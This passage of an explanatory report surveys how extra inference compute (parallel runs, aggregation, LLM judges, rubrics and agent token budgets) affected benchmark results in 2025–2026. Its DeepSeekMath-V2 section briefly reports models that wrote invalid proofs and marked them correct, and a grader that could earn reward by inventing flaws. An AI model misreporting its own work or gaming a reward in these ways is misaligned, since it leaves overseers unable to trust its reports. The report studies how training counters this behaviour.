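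The amount of extra reasoning also varied widely. From the reported totals, GPT-5.6 Luna used at most about 92 reasoning tokens per request at low effort, with each request scoring 25 stocks. DeepSeek averaged about 22,000 per request across its low, high and maximum levels. The GPT result therefore tests only a very small amount of reasoning. DeepSeek's results at maximum effort, which also failed to beat no reasoning, are a much stronger test.

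## 2025 and 2026: parallel reasoning and heavy-compute modes

A reasoning-effort setting mostly changes the length of a single reasoning run. Since mid-2025, developers have also sold modes that start several runs on the same question at once. Four ten-minute runs use four times as much compute as one but still finish in about ten minutes if enough chips are free, whereas one run of the same total length takes forty. If one run starts badly, another may still succeed.

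The drawback is that separate runs can't build on each other's results. If one run proves a useful lemma after two minutes, the other three can't use it unless they prove it too. Extra runs also add little if they all tend to make the same mistake.

Suppose a model scores 50% on a test with one run per problem. If it has a 50% chance of solving each problem, its errors are independent. Its errors are correlated if it usually misreads a detail in half the problems, giving it a 10% chance of solving those and a 90% chance of solving the rest.

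| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| One run correct | 50% | 50% |
| At least one of 4 runs correct | 94% | 67% |
| Correct answer returned, if the system finds a correct run 80% of the time | 75% | 54% |
| At least one of 16 runs correct | almost 100% | 91% |

If a single run four times as long scored 70%, it would do worse than the four short runs if their errors were independent. If their errors were correlated, the long run would do better, even if the system could always pick a correct short run when there was one.

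### What the companies sell

Three companies launched parallel modes within a month of each other in 2025, all on expensive subscriptions. xAI released Grok 4 Heavy in July. Elon Musk described it as several agents that work on a problem separately and then compare their work, like a study group.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August to subscribers paying $250 a month. According to Google's description, quoted in Willison's *Deep Think in the Gemini app*, the model generates many ideas at once and may revise or combine them over time. OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro a week later and said it reasons for longer and uses parallel inference compute.

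Google and OpenAI did not say how many lines of reasoning these modes run or how they arrive at one answer. BusinessGhana's *Google rolls out Gemini Deep Think AI* calls Deep Think a multi-agent model that chooses the best of several answers. Google's wording suggests that the lines of reasoning draw on one another before they finish, but it is too vague to confirm this.

Deep Think's scores have risen quickly. The Gemini 3 version usually takes a few minutes to answer. It scored 45.1% on ARC-AGI-2 with code execution, according to Doshi's *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (2025). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* reports 84.6% for the February 2026 version, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. But the February version runs on the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the gap doesn't show how much the parallel reasoning contributed. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4%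 at its ordinary max effort setting, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

OpenAI has disclosed more about GPT-5.6's Ultra setting, which runs four agents by default. As OpenAI's *The builder’s guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026) explains, a lead agent gives subagents parts of the task, and they work in parallel and return their results for it to combine. Ultra therefore divides up the work, whereas voting repeats the whole task. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) includes these scores for the largest model, Sol:

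| Test | One agent | Ultra | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.8% | 91.9% | 28% |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts on the web) | 90.4% | 92.2% | 19% |
| SEC-Bench Pro (demonstrating security flaws) | 71.2% | 74.3% | 11% |

Raschka inferred that Ultra would score about the same as max effort and mainly save time. These gains of two or three points suggest he was roughly right. OpenAI also reports faster results, though it estimated the times by simulation. OpenAI still sells a Pro mode, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, but didn't explain in its announcement how that mode works.

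### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has six problems worth seven points each. Contestants write proofs in two 4.5-hour sessions. In July 2025, an advanced version of Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model both scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Willison noted that both solved the first five problems and missed the sixth.

The two results differed in official status. According to Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, IMO coordinators graded Google's answers, but they did not validate the system that produced them. OpenAI did not enter officially. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that OpenAI kept to the two 4.5-hour sessions and used no internet or other tools, and GDN Online reports that three outside IMO medalists graded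 its answers.

Neither company published the number of parallel runs or how much compute they used. Google said its system explored and combined several possible solutions at once. OpenAI's Noam Brown said its model reasoned for longer and also ran many lines of reasoning in parallel, which he called very expensive. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* infers that some of the key advances behind the gold medals came from productively using much more compute relative to the cost of human work.

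The time limit is one reason to run chains in parallel. At an assumed 100 tokens per second, one chain can generate at most 1.6 million tokens in 4.5 hours, so using more requires several chains at once.

These systems had other advantages besides parallel reasoning. Google had trained its model further on proofs and multi-step problems, and gave it a collection of good solutions and some general hints. The best models in *MathArena* (2025) scored just under 40% on the same problems. The faster version of Deep Think that Google sold to the public reached only bronze level in Google's own tests.

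At the 2026 contest in Shanghai, seven of the 666 human contestants got the full 42 marks. The Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu also reported full marks, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Xiaohongshu said the organizers had graded its answers. AI companies had to submit their answers within a time limit, and received the problems after the human contestants had finished.

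By then, a gold-medal score no longer required parallel runs. Anthropic had Claude Opus 5 write four independent solutions to each problem, without tools and with at most 256,000 output tokens per solution. Reaching that limit would take about 43 minutes at 100 tokens per second. A panel of three AI models accepted all 24 solutions, and human experts gave full marks to the six they graded, one per problem. Anthropic had to resample one solution at lower effort because the model had run out of tokens.

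A good score had also become cheap. In *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, a test by the coding-agent company Cline, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 points, one above the gold-medal cutoff, for $0.12. Claude Fable 5 cost about 140 times as much.

### Combining attempts over several rounds

A system can have the model read several complete attempts and write a new one, instead of taking a vote. This also works for proofs and programs, which are hard to vote on because they rarely match exactly. The new attempt can reuse a correct step from one that ended in a wrong answer. But all the attempts have to fit in the model's context window.

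Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, get around this limit by having the model read a few attempts at a time and repeating the process. Their method, RSA, works as follows:

1. The model writes 16 separate attempts.
2. The software draws 16 random groups of four attempts. An attempt may appear in several groups.
3. The model reads the question and one group, and writes an improved attempt. It does this for every group.
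4. The 16 new attempts replace the old ones, and steps 2 and 3 repeat.
5. After the last of ten rounds, the software returns one attempt at random.

A correct attempt can spread even if it is rare. If only one of the 16 attempts is correct, it has a 4 in 16 chance of appearing in each of the next round's 16 groups, so it appears in four of them on average. The expected number of correct attempts then grows if the model adopts it more than a quarter of the time. With groups of two, the model would have to adopt it more than half the time. A persuasive wrong attempt can spread in the same way.

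The table gives accuracy for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model. In self-refinement, the model repeatedly rewrites a single attempt.

| Test | One attempt | Self-refinement, 10 steps | Majority vote, 160 attempts | One round of aggregation | RSA, 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 43.9% | 53.3% | 68.3% | 56.5% | 73.2% |
| HMMT 2025 | 27.2% | 39.2% | 35.0% | 36.2% | 47.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 49.6% | 51.4% | not possible | 51.9% | 56.7% |
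| SuperGPQA | 41.9% | 43.5% | 48.2% | 45.9% | 47.4% |

RSA beat the vote on both mathematics contests but not on SuperGPQA, where the multiple-choice format suits voting. Both used 160 attempts, but RSA also reads four earlier attempts for every new one. If all attempts are equally long, RSA processes about 4.6 times as many tokens as the vote. It would cost about 1.6 times as much if input tokens cost a sixth as much as output tokens, as they did for GPT-5.6 at launch. Its ten rounds also have to run one after another.

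RSA also improves stronger models, raising Gemini 3 Flash's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 37.8% to 59.3%. Venkatraman and colleagues report that this beat Gemini 3 Deep Think at about a tenth of the cost. However, they used the public evaluation puzzles, whereas ARC Prize verifies scores on non-public ones.

The method mostly spreads correct answers that are already among the attempts. As the rounds continued, the accuracy of a single attempt approached the share of problems that at least one current attempt solved. Starting with more attempts raises that limit, but good ideas then take more rounds to spread.

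Training can make a model better or worse at RSA. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model worse at it on four of five tests, probably because the model was trained only to answer questions directly. Training it to combine attempts as well gave better results than ordinary training on all five tests.

### Models that learn to split their reasoning

In RSA, the software sets how many attempts to make and when to combine them, but a model can also learn to do this. *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models* (Pan et al., 2025) trained a model to use two commands. "Spawn" starts several child threads, each with its own instructions, and "join" returns their results to the parent. This uses less of the parent's context window, which doesn't have to hold everything the children generated.

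They tested it on Countdown, a game in which the player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers and reach a target. With a context window of 4,000 tokens, the method solved 83.4% of the problems, compared with 60.0% for a model that reasoned in a single chain. With about 20,000 tokens in total, it solved 80.1%, compared with 66.6% for the single-chain model.

Later in 2025, ThreadWeaver applied a similar idea to Qwen3-8B and competition mathematics. It averaged 71.9% accuracy on six tests, about the same as comparable models that reason sequentially, and was up to 1.53 times as fast.

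The speedup is limited because the parent has to wait for the slowest thread. Suppose a model takes 5 steps to divide up a task, its four threads take 10, 12, 15 and 40 steps, and combining the results takes another 5. The total work is 87 steps, but the delay is 5 + 40 + 5 = 50, so four threads make the model only 1.7 times as fast.

Moonshot used this kind of measure to train the agent swarm in Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. A lead agent learned through reinforcement learning to create subagents and assign them work, while the subagents' parameters stayed fixed. Lead agents tended to revert to doing everything in sequence, so Moonshot rewarded them for working in parallel early in training and gradually removed that reward. The swarm can use up to 100 subagents, and Moonshot reports that it finishes up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. OpenAI says it also trained GPT-5.6 to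 divide work among agents.

### Parallel and sequential reasoning at equal budgets

Sequential reasoning has the clearest advantage when each step depends on the one before. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps with two options each, and a wrong choice shows only when the next steps fail. A run long enough for all 20 steps can work through the whole problem, but a run half as long has to guess 10 of them, and guesses them all correctly about once in 1,000 attempts. It therefore takes about 1,000 short runs to match one run of twice the length. Mirtaheri and colleagues (2025) proved that sequential reasoning can have this kind of exponential advantage on problems about whether two points in a network are connected.

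R1's results on mathematics contests support the same conclusion, since its long chains did far better than a vote among GPT-4o's short ones for a similar number of tokens. In the RSA experiments, ten steps of self-refinement beat a vote among 160 attempts on HMMT. The vote did better on AIME, but it used 16 times as many attempts. The most common answer was probably wrong more often on HMMT than on AIME, and adding votes doesn't correct that.

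Parallel reasoning does better than extending a single chain once further reasoning adds little. Ghosal and colleagues (2025) found that voting among separate chains beat forcing one chain to continue with the same budget. Very long chains also take more compute per token, because each new token attends to all the earlier ones. For hard problems, Snell and colleagues' results suggest combining parallel and sequential reasoning by running several chains that each revise their own answers.

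How much a team of agents helps depends largely on whether the task divides into independent parts. Anthropic compared a single Claude Opus 5 agent that could use 10 million tokens with a team of ten that could use a million each. On BrowseComp, where agents can follow different leads separately, the team scored 93.6%, about 3 points more than the best single agent, and was 5.9 times as fast. A team of five was already 5.6 times as fast, so the other five agents saved little time.

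In ProgramBench, agents rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation, and the program's parts have to work together. A team of five agents reached a score of 60% only 2.2 times as fast as a single agent, and used more tokens.

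## 2025 and 2026: tasks without an automatic checker

A system that runs ten agents on a programming task can test each result and keep one that passes. No such test exists for an essay, medical advice or a research plan. Generating more samples still improves the best one, but the system has to identify it, usually by using a language model as a judge.

The accuracy of the judge limits what the extra samples are worth. Suppose that the quality of a model's answers and the judge's scores both follow normal distributions, with correlation ρ. The judge then picks the better of two random answers with probability

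1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

Taking the highest-scoring of n answers improves quality over a single answer by an average of ρ·m(n) standard deviations, where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Judge picks the better of two answers | Gain from 4 samples | Gain from 16 | Gain from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 1.03 | 1.77 | 3.24 |
| 77% | 0.77 | 1.32 | 2.43 |
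| 60% | 0.32 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

With the weakest of these judges, 1,000 samples are worth about as much as four samples with a perfect one.

Judging an answer is easier than producing one when the judge can point to something specific, such as a false step in a proof. One false step is enough to reject the proof, and a reader who could never have found the proof may still notice it. Judging is about as hard when it takes the same knowledge or foresight as producing the answer, as with a plan for an experiment nobody has run. Programs without tests can also be hard to judge. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) combined longer reasoning, several answers at once and rounds of revision, with either a person or a model judging the attempts. The model judge gave competitive results on olympiad mathematics and physics, but did worse than the human judge on problems from the 2025 informatics olympiad.

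### Sampling the judge

A conventional reward model outputs the same number each time it reads the same answer, so running it again adds nothing. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter judge whose output varies between runs. For each question, it writes principles that a good answer should meet, criticizes the candidate answers against them, and scores each answer from 1 to 10. The software repeats this with the answers in a new order and adds up the scores. A second model can discard the half of the judgements that look least reliable.

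The table shows DeepSeek-GRM's overall score on four benchmarks that test whether a judge picks the right answer from a set.

| Judgements per question | All judgements count | Worse half discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9% | |
| 8 | 70.6% | 72.0% |
| 32 | 71.0% | 72.8% |

These gains are smaller when measured against greedy decoding, because random sampling makes a single judgement worse. One greedy judgement scored 69.9%, and using 32 sampled judgements added only about one point to that, or three with the filter. The principles did matter, since a version trained without them scored 68.0% with eight judgements.

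The curve flattens because summing the scores removes only errors that differ between judgements. Suppose the real differences in quality have a variance of 1, the judge's random error has a variance of 4, and the error it repeats every time has a variance of 2. The judge then picks the better of two answers 62% of the time with one judgement, 68% with eight and 69% with 32, and can never reach 70% however many judgements are added.

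Liu and colleagues also found that, on one benchmark, 32 sampled judgements from their smaller model roughly matched a single judgement from a version with 671 billion parameters. The larger version uses only about 37 billion parameters per token, so if all the judgements are the same length, the 32 from the smaller model take about 23 times as much arithmetic. DeepSeek-R1, a general-purpose model that reasons at length, did worse on a sample of 300 questions than a trained judge with 236 billion parameters.

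### Rubrics

A rubric lists weighted criteria for a good answer to a particular question. The judge decides which criteria the answer meets, and the score is the sum of their weights. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that the usual automatic check is a rubric whose only criterion is whether the answer matches the known correct answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a system that did better when trained with both automatic checks and rubrics than with either alone.

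Writing a rubric for every question takes expert time, so researchers have tried to have models write them. In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), a model uses its own samples to write a reference answer, then derives a rubric from it. The paper tested this on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians. For all three models tested, the model-written rubrics worked better as training rewards than asking a judge whether an answer matched the reference. For two of them, they worked about as well as the physicians' rubrics. A Llama model trained this way scored 0.38, compared with 0.28 after fine-tuning on the reference answers. This is some of the better evidence that extra compute can improve advice, although the compute is used in training, and longer reasoning has done little for HealthBench scores.

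### Pairwise tournaments

Comparing two answers is often easier than scoring each one. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) uses a knockout tournament of eight answers. Five judges compare each pair, each on a single aspect such as logical soundness, and the answer with more votes advances. Each judge compares the pair in both orders, and if the two results differ, the software picks one at random.

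In these results, GPT-5.2 wrote the answers and the smaller GPT-5-mini judged them. In the chess task, the model suggests a move in a grandmaster game, and a chess engine rates the chosen move in pawns.

| Way of choosing among eight answers | HMMT | Humanity's Last Exam | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 26.9% | 12.0% | 1.87 |
| Trained reward model | 30.1% | 11.7% | 1.67 |
| Five aspects, one answer at a time | 36.6% | 12.7% | 1.86 |
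| Pairs, asking five times which is better | 31.2% | 11.0% | 1.52 |
| Pairs, five aspects | 39.8% | 15.0% | 1.98 |

The tournament did best in 14 of 15 combinations of model and test. Comparing pairs was not enough by itself, since a judge that only picked the better answer did worse than a majority vote on two of these three tests, even with five tries.

When one answer was right and the other wrong, the judges chose the right one in 78% to 92% of matches, depending on the model and test. A correct answer against seven wrong ones has to win three matches in a row, so it would win the tournament 48% to 79% of the time if the matches are independent. The tournament also takes 70 judgements of two answers each, compared with 40 judgements of one answer each when answers are judged separately. Chess was the only task without a single right answer, and Guan and Du did not test long-form writing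 or summaries.

### A model that grades its own proofs

The most complete demonstration of judging without an automatic checker is in mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, November 2025) describes a model that DeepSeek trained to find flaws in proofs, including its own. Models trained only on final answers often wrote invalid proofs and then marked them as correct.

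DeepSeek first trained a proof grader. It collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and had mathematicians mark a sample of the proofs. A complete proof got 1, one with minor errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to train the grader to list a proof's issues and give it a mark. The reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between the grader's mark and the mathematician's.

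Under this reward, a grader that gives a bad proof a 0 earns full reward even if the flaw it describes doesn't exist. DeepSeek therefore had mathematicians mark the grader's reports too, and trained a second grader to check whether the reported flaws were real and justified the mark. It then multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's mark. The second grader's average mark for the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the first grader's marks for proofs stayed as accurate as before.

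The proof generator came next. It writes a proof and then a report on that proof in the grader's format, including a mark. Its reward is

0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · q,

where s is the grader's mark for the proof, s′ is the generator's own mark, and q is the quality of the generator's report. If q is 1, the rewards are:

| Grader's mark | Generator's own mark | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
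| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a flaw always pays better than hiding it, and fixing the flaw before submitting pays better still.

As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, so the grader needed new training data. DeepSeek used more inference compute to label new proofs. The grader examined each proof many times, and the second grader voted on whether each reported flaw was real. A proof with enough confirmed flaws got the lowest mark reported, and one with no confirmed flaws got a 1. DeepSeek sent unclear cases to a person or discarded them. The method works because confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one. In the last two rounds of training, the automatic labels replaced human ones entirely.

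For the hardest problems, the finished model starts with 64 proofs and examines each 64 times, writing a report each time. It selects the 64 proofs with the highest scores and pairs each with eight of its reports, preferably ones that found a flaw. It then writes a revised proof for every pair, which gives 512 new proofs per round. The search stops when a proof passes all 64 examinations, or after 16 rounds. If every new proof also gets 64 examinations, one problem can take about 8,000 proofs and half a million reports.

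Passing all 64 examinations is a demanding standard. If each examination has a 90% chance of missing a certain flaw, independently of the others, the chance that all 64 miss it is only 0.1%. But if the grader wrongly objects to a sound proof 5% of the time, that proof passes all 64 only 4% of the time, so invented flaws had to become rare. More examinations also won't help if the model can't detect a certain kind of mistake at all.

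Mathematicians therefore marked the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the same five that Google's and OpenAI's systems had solved that July. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. On problems it failed to solve, it usually identified the real flaws in its own proofs. The three contests had only 24 problems in total, but marks from mathematicians are much stronger evidence than a high score from the model's own grader.

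### Judging research proposals

The value of a research proposal depends on how the research would turn out, so nobody can refute one by pointing to a false step. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 questions. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, they agreed with other researchers' preferences only 53% of the time. The benchmark includes only 92 pairs of proposals, for which a researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart. Estimated agreement on these is 77%.

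The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of the pairs. Random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests this size, so Fable 5's score is barely distinguishable from chance, and most of the other models' scores are not distinguishable from it. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents.

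Extra compute seemed to help Fable 5, whose score rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at max. When it rated proposals one at a time, its score rose from 46% to 58%. No other model improved in both formats.

The errors are a problem for anyone who wants to sample many research ideas and keep the best, because best-of-n always compares answers to the same question. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about 4 of the 18 same-question pairs right. On those 18 pairs, the models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy by 17 points, or about three pairs.

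A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance. The researchers spent about ten minutes per proposal, and the models used few tokens and couldn't search the web. A judge that could read the related literature or run a small pilot experiment might do better, but that would test a different kind of judging, which would require far more time and computation.

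### Biases that selection amplifies

Best-of-n selects for everything that raises the judge's score. Suppose the score has a correlation of 0.3 with quality and 0.6 with length, and that quality and length are unrelated. The best-scoring of 16 answers is then expected to be 0.53 standard deviations above average in quality and 1.06 above average in length. With 1,000 answers, it is expected to be 0.97 above average in quality and 1.94 in length. If very long answers are worse, quality eventually falls as the number of answers grows.

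The judge's own score hides this problem, since it rises by 1.77 standard deviations with 16 answers, more than three times the real gain in quality. A different judge, or preferably people, should therefore evaluate the result. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) keeps its judge out of the selection for this reason. Two of its authors also scored 100 answers without seeing the judge's scores. Their ranking correlated with the judge's at 0.79, slightly higher than the 0.73 between the two authors. But those answers covered the whole range of scores, and samples from a single model are usually closer in quality and harder to rank.

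A judge's preference for its own model family affects the choice only when the candidates come from several models or when people wrote some of them. If one model wrote them all, they all get the same bonus. Even then, a judge from the same family may share the generator's misconceptions. Guan and Du mostly paired generators and judges from the same family, so their results don't show how much this matters.

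Explicit criteria can counteract some biases. When Guan and Du added a judge for conciseness and gave it three votes, the chosen mathematics solutions became 8% to 16% shorter, and the number of correct answers fell by at most three on any test.

### Choosing among stories

General-purpose judges can do badly on fiction. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) asked judges to pick the preferred story from each of 1,133 sets of four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. GPT-4o did best among existing judges, at 66.3%. InternLM2-20B-Reward scored 21.3%, although it gets 90.2% on Reward Bench, a widely used general test of reward models. Best-of-n with that judge would probably produce worse stories than picking at random. The existing judges tended to prefer AI-written stories to human ones, and were generally better at recognizing fluent stories than well-constructed ones.

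Xia and colleagues then trained their own judge on about 100,000 pairs of stories, many of them based on human writing and readers' reactions to it. It was right 75.0% of the time, compared with 53.5% for Qwen3-8B, the model it started from. When it chose among newly generated stories, people generally preferred its choices to those of other reward models. The 75.0% figure may somewhat overstate its accuracy, because four language models proposed most of the preferred stories in the benchmark before people checked them. The comparison on newly generated stories is better evidence that a judge trained for one kind of writing selects better stories from the same samples.

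## 2026: agents with budgets of millions of tokens

An agent can often check its work without a separate judge, by running a program and reading the error message or by looking up a fact. Each result gives the model new information, so an agent can benefit from far more tokens than a model that only reasons. By 2026 a single run could use tens of millions of tokens, and test scores depended heavily on how many tokens the evaluators allowed.

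### Search agents in 2025

OpenAI's BrowseComp benchmark, from April 2025, has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check. GPT-4o with web access answered 1.9% of them correctly. Deep Research, an agent that OpenAI had trained for long searches, answered 51.5% correctly, and its accuracy rose smoothly with the compute it used for browsing.

Two months later, Anthropic described its own search agents in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). A lead agent sends subagents to pursue separate lines of research and combines their findings. In Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp results, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought the share to 95%. This is a correlation on one test that rewards long searches. Switching from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance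 more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did.

### How a run reaches millions of tokens

An agent works in a loop. The model writes reasoning and a command, such as a web search or a test of its code. Software carries out the command, adds the result to the transcript and calls the model again. If a test fails, the model can revise its work or start over. The model reads the whole transcript at every call, and those tokens count toward a total token budget each time.

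Suppose each call adds 1,000 tokens to the transcript. The hundredth call processes 100,000 tokens, and the first hundred calls together process about 5 million. A budget of 30 million tokens covers only about 245 calls.

The transcript also has to fit in the model's context window, so many agents use compaction, in which the model summarizes its earlier work and continues from the summary. If a 5,000-token summary replaces the transcript whenever it reaches 130,000 tokens, 30 million tokens are enough for about 470 calls. But the summary may leave out a detail that matters later.

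Subagents save tokens in a similar way, because each starts with a short transcript. Ten subagents making ten calls apiece together process about 550,000 tokens, compared with 5 million for one agent making a hundred calls. The lead agent's own calls reduce this saving.

### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), is the most systematic study of large budgets. It tested three generations of Anthropic and OpenAI models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. It also included AISI's earlier results on two cybersecurity benchmarks, which covered ten models on one and five on the other.

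Each model made five runs per task in each of two conditions. With feedback, the software marked each submitted answer correct or incorrect, and the run ended at the first correct one. (On HealthBench, it gave a partial score instead.) Without feedback, it confirmed only that it had saved the answer. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but the run ended early if a second model judged three in a row equivalent. Compaction began at 130,000 tokens.

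The table compares scores at the largest commonly used budget with scores at AISI's limit, averaged over the models and both conditions. The last column, calculated from the others, adjusts for the large differences in how much the budgets increased.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget, tokens | AISI's limit | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
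| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Scores on HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro barely rose, but HealthBench's budget grew 625-fold while SWE-Bench Pro's slightly less than doubled. TerminalBench scores rose little only because the usual budget was already close to the limit, and all six models were still improving when the test stopped. The FrontierMath gain is very uncertain because it is between one and two of the benchmark's 12 problems.

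On the cybersecurity tests, the limits were 50 million tokens for each of 71 short exercises and 100 million for The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network. All ten models tested on the short exercises were still improving at the limit, as were three of the five tested on The Last Ones. Of the other two, the oldest had stopped improving at a low level and the newest at a high one.

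These scores count a run as successful if any of its answers was correct, even without feedback. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Scores didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro.

### What feedback and newer models changed

Submitting more than once helped on every benchmark, and feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where later submissions added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions, so the models couldn't just try each option. Feedback helped less on programming tasks, where a user's own tests can provide it. On SWE-Bench Pro, later submissions added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without.

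Many runs ended long before the budget ran out. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, at least 92% of the unsuccessful runs stopped because the model kept repeating an answer. A larger budget would not have helped these runs, because the model had no new approaches left to try.

McFadyen and colleagues also examined how newer models improved in reach (the share of tasks a model solved in at least two runs), reliability (how often it solved those tasks) and efficiency (how many tokens it needed for them). Reach increased on all six benchmarks with more than one task, and reliability increased on all of these except HealthBench. Newer models needed fewer tokens on four of the six, but there was no clear reduction on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

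Efficiency is hard to compare because newer models solve harder tasks, which may take more tokens. The overall pattern was the same when the comparison included only tasks that every model solved. Since progress came mostly from reach and reliability, a small fixed budget can hide much of the difference between old and new models.

### One long run or ten short ones

The same recorded runs can be used to compare one run with ten separate runs that share the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten solves it.

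| Benchmark | One run with the whole budget | Ten runs with a tenth each | Total budget at which ten runs become better |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |

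On software and mathematics tasks that require tools, a short run often ends before it has made enough progress, so splitting the budget across several runs helps only when the total is large. On questions that need no tools, splitting helps at much smaller budgets. The HealthBench figure is inflated because the analysis counted any answer above the median score as a success, and ten runs give ten chances to exceed it.

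Newer models gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long run, although a sample of 12 problems is small for comparing individual models.

Parallel agents can also share discoveries while they work, unlike the separate runs in this comparison. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shared directory for notes and results. On ARC-AGI-3, a team of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents solved about as many games as a group of separate agents four times its size. A team of 33 agents solved 8.0%, compared with 4.6% for 33 separate agents. In another test, four agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol had to write the smallest program that could recognize handwritten digits with the required accuracy. The team's program took 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for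 the best of four separate agents and 2,461 for the previous record. Separate agents could do better when compute was limited or when there was no clear measure of progress.

### Token budgets and time horizons

In the summer of 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* explained why fixed budgets affect long tasks most. Its researchers took 78 cybersecurity exercises and 211 software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. For each task, they compared the time a skilled person would need with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. Tokens rose roughly in proportion to

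(human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0.

By this rule, a 40-hour task needs 13 to 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. AISI's rough examples rise much faster, from thousands of tokens for a minute of human work to millions for an hour and billions for a week. The relationship is therefore too imprecise to set a token budget for a particular task. Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, and more efficient models may need fewer tokens.

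The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so every attempt would have failed under a 10-million-token limit.

A token limit therefore caps a model's measured time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a given probability. Suppose models need about a million tokens to do an hour of human work, and four successive models have true horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, their measured horizons would be about 1, 2, 2.5 and 2.5 hours. Progress would appear to stop even though the true horizon doubled each time.

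AISI found a milder version of this effect in its cybersecurity exercises. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon at an 80% chance of success from roughly 2 hours to 14. Among models released over the previous year, the upward trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget, which would shorten a doubling time of eight months, for example, to five. However, these estimates cover only narrow cybersecurity tasks, and newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

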